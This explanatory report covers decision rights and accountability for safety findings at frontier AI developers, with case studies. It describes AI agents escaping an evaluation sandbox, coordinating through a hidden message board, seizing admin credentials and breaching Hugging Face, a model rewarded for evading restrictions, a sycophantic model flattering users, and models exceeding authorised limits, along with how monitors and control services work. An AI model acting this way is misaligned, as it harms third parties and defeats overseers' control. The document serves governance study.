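# Decision rights and accountability for safety findings inside AI developers

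## What a safety finding is, and what it means to own, decide and answer for one

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier developers. Each employs staff to look for ways its models could do harm by testing what a model can do, attacking its safeguards and reading logs of what it did. These staff produce safety findings, which are documented results or observations that suggest a model, safeguard or practice may cause harm and that require a decision. The person who makes a finding often cannot act on it. For example, a researcher may show on Friday that a model will help a stranger break into a hospital's network, but the company will still release the model on Monday as planned unless someone with authority over the release changes the plan.

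For the gravest risks, developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds of dangerous capability, the safeguards that go with them and the roles of the people who apply them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, specifies who receives which report and what they may do next. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these details may change. The 2025 version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Findings about smaller harms need another route to a decision.

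### Kinds of finding

The most orderly kind of safety finding is an evaluation result, which comes from a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to an internal committee. In August 2026, OpenAI evaluated an unreleased model named Astra and concluded that it could not rule out the top level of cyber capability, "Critical". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and told the public.

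A red-team report comes from people who attack a model or its safeguards, for instance by trying to talk the model out of its refusals. It is usually about whether a safeguard works, while an evaluation is more often about what the model could do without one.

A monitoring alert is sent by software that checks models as they run and pages someone when it detects a suspicious action. The activity is usually still going on when the page arrives, so the person on call may have minutes to decide what to do. An incident is a harm or breach that has already happened. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

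A missing safeguard is easier to overlook because its absence has no visible effect. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on the evaluations behind the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

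The last kind of finding is a staff warning, in which an employee reports that a practice looks unsafe, perhaps without a measurement to support it. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework and promises to track and investigate them.

These kinds differ in how much of a finding's route is set before the finding exists. A scheduled evaluation has a form, a recipient and a list of possible outcomes before anyone runs it, while an email from a worried engineer has only the addressee the engineer happened to pick. The informal kinds probably get lost more often, though this is an inference from how companies handle them, and no one has counted.

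### The decisions they call for

| Decision | What somebody has to settle | A finding that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on | Whether a training run continues, pauses or goes back to an earlier version | Reviewers see a model learning to cheat on its tasks |
| Use internally | Whether the developer's own staff and systems may use the model (internal deployment) | Monitoring does not cover the tools that staff would give it |
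| Release | Whether customers get the model, and when | Evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability |
| Restrict | Who may use the model, and with which features | Red-teamers get past its refusals |
| Disclose | Whom to tell outside the company, and how soon | A model has reached another firm's systems |

One finding can raise several of these at once, as the Astra result did. Release attracts the most attention but comes late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions and recommends recording the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Similarly, OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, but during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release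 it.

### The people involved

Evaluators design and run the tests. Safety researchers study why models misbehave and build safeguards. Security staff protect the company's networks and the files that make up its trained models, and are often on call for alerts. Research leads run the training, and product leads work towards launch dates. Executives settle conflicts among these groups and control money and staff. The board of directors oversees the executives.

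Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. The advisory group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, because the leadership may decide without it.

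### Deciding, doing and answering

In ordinary speech, "she's responsible for safety" can mean that she does the safety work, makes the decisions, or takes the blame. Anyone assigning authority has to distinguish these three meanings.

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular choice and have others carry it out. If a vice-president is allowed to order a pause but the engineers ignore the order, the vice-president has formal authority (the right as written in rules or contracts) but not real authority (effective control over what happens). Stop authority is the decision right to halt a training run, a test, an internal use or a release without first getting anyone's agreement.

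Responsibility is the duty to do a task. Accountability, as Bovens (2007) defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions and wanted a test strict enough to show whether an official was accountable. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from merely passing on information. The consequences need not actually follow, and they can be informal. Both a ruined reputation and a forum's veto count.

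Some familiar practices fail this test. A developer that publishes its evaluation results is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine them and reach a judgement. Consulting experts before a release is valuable, but it is not accountability, which looks back at what somebody did. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that recording who decided, and why, gives answerability, which becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

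Role clarity is how well people know what is expected of them and what they may decide, and its opposite is role ambiguity. The remaining term is the owner of a finding, the one named person who must bring it to a decision and see that decision carried out. An owner need not be the decider. (Rosenbacke and colleagues use "decision owner" for the person who decides, which is a different job.)

An invented case shows how these terms differ. A developer plans to release a coding model on a Monday. The Thursday before, a red-teamer discovers that the filter against requests for malicious software fails when they are written in Welsh. A programme manager owns the finding. An engineer is responsible for repairing the filter and testing it again. The head of launches holds the decision right, so he may ship on Monday, ship with the affected feature turned off, or wait. The chief executive, who delegated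 that right to him, is accountable, because the board can ask her why the model shipped and dismiss her if her answer is poor.

If the engineer finishes late, she has failed in her responsibility but has not made a decision. If the head of launches ships against the red-teamer's recommendation, he is overriding it, which he has the right to do. If the board then asks the chief executive about the head of launches and she replies that the engineer should have worked faster, she is complaining about a task instead of answering for the person who made the decision.

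Role clarity belongs to the group rather than to any one person, so measuring it means asking all five separately on Thursday evening who can move the date. If the red-teamer names the chief executive and the programme manager names the engineer, the company has role ambiguity, however neat its organisation chart. Awkwardly, the person who explains the decision in this case did not make it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the board address its questions to the head of launches by name.

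### When doing nothing is correct

Some findings should lead to no action. Alerts can be false, a test can measure the wrong thing, and a real risk can be too small to justify a delay. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend "no further action" after reading a Capabilities Report.

What happened after a finding therefore cannot show whether it was handled well. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff determined the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Whether the June decision was a fault depends on what the staff knew that day, whether the decision was theirs to make and whether they gave reasons for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose much the same standard for reviews, saying reviewers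 should ask whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. They argue that judging people by results encourages behaviour like that of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

Their standard relies on a decision record, written before anyone acts, that sets out the evidence, the objections, who decided and why. A company can write a tidy record of a foolish decision, so somebody still has to read the reasons and judge them. The fault to look for is a finding that nobody with authority has considered and answered, not a lack of action in itself.

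### Five places where a finding can stall

A safety finding can stall at five points between discovery and action, and may stall more than once. Each point needs a different fix, so it helps to know where a finding has stalled. For example, naming an owner does not help if the chief executive has already rejected the finding.

Sometimes nobody understands what they have seen. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting to an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the board existed. The remedy is to give someone the job of putting scattered signals together, and to set a deadline and a default, which is what happens to the activity if nobody decides in time. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which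 gives people time to work out what happened.

A finding may also be understood by six people who each assume that another has taken it up. The remedy is to name an owner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that a designated senior employee answer for the developer's response to assessors' findings, arguing that this makes action more likely. Having a committee does not ensure that there is an owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores published policies, gives one developer 90% for its management risk committee, 75% for its rules on whether to proceed, and 0% for risk owners, because its framework does not mention any. These scores cover only the written policy, and the company's practice could be better or worse.

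Some owners of a safety finding can only recommend what to do about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. They are describing the whole industry, but the same split can exist within a single company. An owner should have either a decision right over a defined set of cases, including stop authority where delay is dangerous, or a guaranteed route, by a set date, to the person who holds that right. Many owners should have only the route, since someone who works closely on one risk may be badly placed to weigh it against everything else.

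The decider may then say no. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that executives set aside a warning from two employees to meet release deadlines; OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. A refusal with reasons is an answer, and it may be the right one. If the reasons look bad, the owner needs a way to escalate the finding, which means moving it to a higher or separate decision-maker. The override and its reasons should be on record so that the second decision-maker can see what the first one knew.

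Finally, a good decision can fail to be carried out. An executive orders a fix, the engineers move to another project before making it, and a month later everyone believes it is in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "decoupling", a term from institutional theory, to describe organisations whose formal procedures no longer match what their people do. A fix can also be made on time and still fail. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, but the agents had a new message board by the date the company gives for the rebuild. The remedy is for the owner to keep the finding open until someone has tested the result, and for the decider to answer for both the order and whether it took effect.

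## How findings have been ignored, delayed or acted on at AI developers

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents (programs that run on its models and take actions by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. People at OpenAI had already received at least four relevant warnings: two employees had emailed executives, a team had noticed odd behaviour in late May, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and a shared service had crashed on 4 July. The warnings stalled for different reasons.

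### The emails about monitoring

Months before the attack, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages while reporting for the New York Times. They write in their article, which DT Next also carried, that executives told the employees the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

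Other staff told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The reporters do not say who answered the emails, so the refusal cannot be attributed to Brockman or Stuckey. OpenAI's framework reserves decisions about the most serious risks for the chief executive or a designee, but it is unclear whether anyone considered monitoring a test to be such a decision.

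As the two employees said, there was a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company claims to have always watched its agents closely, though only in the "highest risk workloads". OpenAI evidently did not include a test of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off in that category.

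Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company takes any security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognises "a need to move faster".

This warning reached people with authority, who said no, citing the release date. Nobody outside the company knows whether they weighed the risk first or wrote down why they accepted it. It is also unclear how much the extra monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that monitors would have caught the attack early, but the estimate is for its current system, which it tuned using what it learned from the attack. A monitor switched on in the spring might have missed the agents' behaviour.

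### What staff saw between May and July

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The "message board" was a set of notes that agents left for one another in a shared software service, although they were supposed to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | OpenAI mentions no stop and no escalation |
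| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation who were using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found unauthorised accounts and signs of administrator-level control | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known gaps |
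| 7 July | No new warning | Cybersecurity evaluations started again |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the board in May or say whom it told. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which reported that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. By that account, the finding stalled because nobody understood it. There may also have been nobody responsible for acting on it, since a team that sees something strange in someone else's experiment can easily assume that the experimenters know.

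The delay made the problem worse. The model behind most of the attack was still in training in May and June. OpenAI found that this model's agents, which rebuilt the board on 8 July, had trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. In some training tasks the model earned a reward after getting round its restrictions, which would have taught it to do so again. Someone who paused the run in May would have been dealing with a few agents' odd behaviour, which by July had become closer to a habit.

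The June alert is harder to judge. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the word "determined" instead. If the staff determined it, they held the decision right and used it. If they only advised, somebody else either decided or failed to, and OpenAI has not named that person. In the staff's defence, a test of hacking ability will set off intrusion alarms even when it goes to plan, which probably made this alert easy to dismiss. But agents had obtained administrator credentials for the shared service the day before the alert, and they kept using them for another week, stopping only when their activity brought the service down.

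By 5 July the finding had a formal incident, a response team and leaders in charge, but those leaders did not know about the message board. The researchers knew about it, and so did some of the people who handle security alerts, because responders had identified it eight days earlier, on 27 June.

They therefore fixed the problem they could see, an apparent software flaw. They blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI does not name who approved the restart. The finding had led to a decision to act, but the repair did not hold. It was too narrow because nobody had passed on what the May team and the June responders knew.

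OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter public version that they "should have". In the shorter version, it also concedes that weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs contributed to the incident. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. Those rights cover nearly every choice in the table, which suggests that staff did not know in June who held them, although OpenAI does not say so. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the company ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI replies, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that he is singling it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

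Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the evaluations restarted and excludes the earlier warnings. OpenAI's account is more believable because it is an admission, but outside lawyers took part in the company's response, and Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that same week. The account may well be accurate about what happened but leave out details about who made the decisions.

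### Warnings about ordinary security

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that employees raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get hold of sensitive information. Some of them came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

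One of their complaints was that the company kept most of its code in a single store, where staff could read about projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. The article also cites one source who says that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. If that is right, the company did act on the warnings, but only after the attack. The warnings had reached the board, so they did not stall for lack of escalation. Five people's recollections are not enough to establish whether the leaders rejected the warnings or listened but made nobody responsible for acting on them.

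Findings from outsiders were delayed too. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works there, told the Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such flaws and reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Everyone who could act was willing to, but the finding had no owner to take it to them. A researcher without contacts at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

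Researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems and, in July, reached someone with authority there, Stuckey. He wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to messages that DT Next describes. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on the flaws that independent researchers raised.

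### Testers' unease about a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the launch, reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

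Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. Those in charge of the launch knew about the testers' unease but relied on the favourable results and released the update on 25 April. OpenAI writes only that "we" made the decision, without naming anyone. By that Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

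OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked fine.

The testers' concern reached the people deciding on the launch, who overrode it. Their decision was more defensible than the outcome suggests, since "slightly off" is a weak reason to hold back a product that users seem to like, and testers probably say such things about many models that turn out well. But the favourable numbers did little to address the concern, because none of the evaluations measured what was bothering the testers, and users are unlikely to rate a model lower for agreeing with them. OpenAI had framed the decision as a choice between launching the model and withholding it, when someone could have asked the testers to spend another two days finding out what felt wrong.

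### The debate over telling the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the finding concerned a user rather than a model, and OpenAI had to decide whether to disclose it. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

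OpenAI said the account's activity had not met its standard for going to the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting, and later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account. British Columbia has sued the company for allegedly failing to report the shooter's activity, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

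Procedurally, this went better than anything that happened before the Hugging Face attack. The system caught the conversations, people read them, and the disagreement reached leaders, who applied a written rule and decided against reporting the user to the police. Whether that decision was a mistake depends on how many other users wrote similar things that year and never hurt anyone, and on how reporting all of them would have affected them. OpenAI has not published those figures. It did change the rule, which was sensible to examine because people had followed it and the result was terrible.

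### A test that skipped its safety board

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, shared a Deployment Safety Board with it. The board was meant to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. That version used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by then. Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used an OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

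OpenAI's directors were among the last to learn that someone had skipped a required approval for the test. According to Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, no executive raised the breach during a long board meeting, and an employee told one of the independent directors about it on the way out. The joint board had formal authority over the test, but Microsoft had the real authority. The finding stalled before it reached anyone who could decide what to do about it, and the people at OpenAI who might have objected heard of it only informally. Kokotajlo said that the safety board, once it knew, did nothing to stop the wider release of Bing. Microsoft maintained that an earlier version of the board had approved that release.

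### Findings that changed a decision

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised during internal tests. OpenAI researchers raised the problem, and on 28 September the company said it would not release the model. Frenkel and colleagues report the decision but do not say who made it.

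As in the emails from earlier in the year, staff at the same company had a safety concern that conflicted with a release date, but this time the release date gave way. There are at least two possible explanations. One is that the researchers in September had test results about the model itself, whereas the two employees had been pointing to something the company was failing to do, which is harder to show with data. The other is that the company's circumstances had changed since the spring. OpenAI had just disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, it had paused training of its most advanced models, and several state attorneys general were taking an interest. Even a company that cared only about its reputation would have been reckless to release a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions that week. Both explanations are probably partly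 right, but one case is not enough to separate them.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier Astra model is a slightly clearer example of a developer acting on a finding. In August OpenAI rated the model as possibly "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework had already committed it to pausing development. Forlini reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer. The new controls add about 20% on average to the computing cost of parts of training, which makes the response harder to dismiss as symbolic. OpenAI still began releasing the model in September, in a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking. It is not entirely clear which finding prompted the pause, because OpenAI said that the controls were "not a direct reaction to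 Hugging Face specifically" but also that the attack had made them more urgent.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and got into real organisations' systems without permission. Google and Meta have disclosed similar escapes. As far as is known, nobody at Anthropic had ignored a warning about its incidents, because nobody had noticed them. Unread evidence in a log does not count as a finding, so a developer can have no record of ignoring findings simply because it has not looked for any.

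### What the cases can show

To judge whether a company listens to its safety staff, one would want to know how many sound and unfounded warnings it heeded, and how many of each it ignored. The public record consists mostly of sound warnings that a company ignored, because reporters, prosecutors and the company itself go back through the messages after something goes wrong. When an executive dismisses an engineer's warning and the engineer turns out to be mistaken, there is no incident to investigate or report. The two employees' emails about monitoring may have been the only such emails that year, or they may have been among twenty others predicting disasters that never came. The published accounts don't show which, though the difference matters for judging the company.

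When a company acts on a finding, it is hard to tell whether the action was necessary. Since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out what it would have done in customers' hands, and the decision may have prevented harm or been too cautious. Companies also choose which cases to announce, and announcing a pause makes them look better than announcing a refusal to pause. There is seldom any record of problems that staff fixed quietly before anyone had to argue about them, though this may be the most common outcome.

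The sources vary in strength. Reporters saw the emails, but the accounts of what executives did next come from employees who were not authorised to speak. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the article. The account of security warnings that began before ChatGPT's launch comes from five people whom Reuters does not name. OpenAI itself is the source for the sycophancy launch and the events of May to July, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the central fact about India. Unnamed employees are often right and have good reason to stay anonymous, but they are also more likely to call a reporter if they lost the argument. The executives who overruled them have said little in public about their reasons.

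OpenAI appears in nearly all of these cases. It suffered the largest known incident and then published a long account of it, and its current and former staff talk to reporters. None of this shows that it handles findings worse than its competitors. The cases show that capable, well-funded developers can lose a finding at any of several points, even when the people involved have seen the danger and said so, but they do not show how often this happens.

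## Who decides at the main frontier developers

OpenAI has not named whoever approved the 7 July restart of its cybersecurity evaluations, and its published rules, which are mostly about releases, do not make clear who had the authority to approve it. The other large developers publish similar documents, most of which explain what staff must measure more clearly than who may act on the result.

The documents used to be even vaguer. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers and found that all three had set conditions for halting development and deployment. On accountability, they had said only that they intended to explore arrangements such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Developers have put more in writing since then, though often only as things they "may" do.

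### Releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework is still its main document on who decides. Staff prepare a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a planned release could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

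The group decides a few matters itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, chooses when to ask for a slower and deeper investigation, and decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This last power matters because if the group decides that an update to an existing model is not covered, the framework requires no report on it, and the chief executive has nothing to accept or reject.

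OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not independent, since the chief executive or a designee appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI does not require the chair to pass on a minority view. OpenAI also says the group "will strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. That is sensible guidance for a committee that might otherwise ask for too much, but OpenAI gives no matching instruction to err on the side of caution.

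OpenAI's wording on the board's powers to review and reverse a decision is looser. The board's Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility", but nothing requires the committee to review a particular release or the chief executive to wait for its review. OpenAI described stronger powers in September 2024, when the committee became an independent board committee that could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* (in Dutch). If the committee still has that power, a few directors can delay a launch on their own. If only the full board can intervene, someone has to convene it first, which could easily take longer than the time left before a launch.

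OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It does not promise to record internally why the chief executive rejected a recommendation. It does promise to publish its reasons for deploying major releases, so there should be some public evidence of an override that led to one, but there might be none if the override let staff keep using a model internally.

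### Training and internal use at OpenAI

The 2025 framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents that only its staff use if they are a substantial advance on what existed before. Where OpenAI foresees severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) to assess.

OpenAI's requirements for using a model internally depend on the kind of danger. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. One rated High for biology needs protection against theft, but OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access. OpenAI lists only security controls for a model rated High because it speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI halts further development until it has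 specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The framework does not clearly cover a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model, like the one that ended at Hugging Face. The test was not a release, and it is debatable whether running a test counts as deployment. The framework in force that week did not name anyone who could stop or restart the test.

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

Under its original Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI created a dedicated Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, and limited deployment or development according to a model's level of risk (summarised in AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but that its April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

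When OpenAI replaced its fixed risk ceiling, it changed who holds the authority as well as how much risk is acceptable. A fixed ceiling settles the decision before anyone has a launch date to protect. Under the newer wording, people must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds because the 2023 ceiling applied to a model's score after safeguards, which also involved judgement. OpenAI now says its former practice of rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards in place was flawed.

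Fortune also reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text is stricter. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, finds that adjusting does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, says publicly that it is adjusting, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are good, but OpenAI does not assign anyone to check them, so the judgement presumably falls to the chief executive, who may have strong commercial reasons to find them met.

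The board's role also changed. When OpenAI announced the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said the advisory group would send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, and that the board could reverse decisions. The 2025 version keeps the board's right to reverse decisions but omits the simultaneous delivery of reports. Directors who no longer receive every report can ask about a finding only if they already know there is one.

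In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its chapter on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The chapter does not name new decision-makers for findings below the 2025 framework's threshold, and it refers readers to that framework's appendix for more detail. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach.

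OpenAI also does not specify who can approve a model for continued development and internal use. It writes only that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved". The document covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the worry is that a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI does specify who may propose changes to the document, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

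### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to the breach and to the finding that the Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. No replacement was publicly known by mid-November.

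In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it had paused some of the work and tightened its controls in the meantime. But it made its first decision about a Critical model under rules that it had just described as out of date.

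OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, about the risk an activity poses, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this standard as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

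According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines let each reviewer veto a training run. The reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Safety Advisory Group has never had this power. Before the reviewers see the safety case, someone other than its author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents. If staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

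The chief executive can ignore the advisory group when deciding on a release, but any one of the three reviewers can stop a training run if unconvinced. The head of safety therefore does not need allies to stop a run. A single mistaken reviewer can also hold up very expensive work. Two of the three reviewers have jobs that are about building better models, so in practice the arrangement may rely heavily on the head of safety.

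Some of this is still tentative. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that reviewers "should" have a veto and that the company is putting the recommendations into effect. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The published accounts do not establish whether the chief executive, who has the last word under the 2025 framework, could overrule a reviewer's veto. A head of safety would want that settled in writing before using one.

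By November the company had begun to enforce the approval step with software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that checks whether each research job is authorised to keep getting output from a model. Every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. This turns formal authority into real authority more dependably than a memo does, because a job that the service does not recognise as authorised gets no output. A chief scientist could not realistically read the safety cases for all the smaller jobs, and Raj does not report who approves them.

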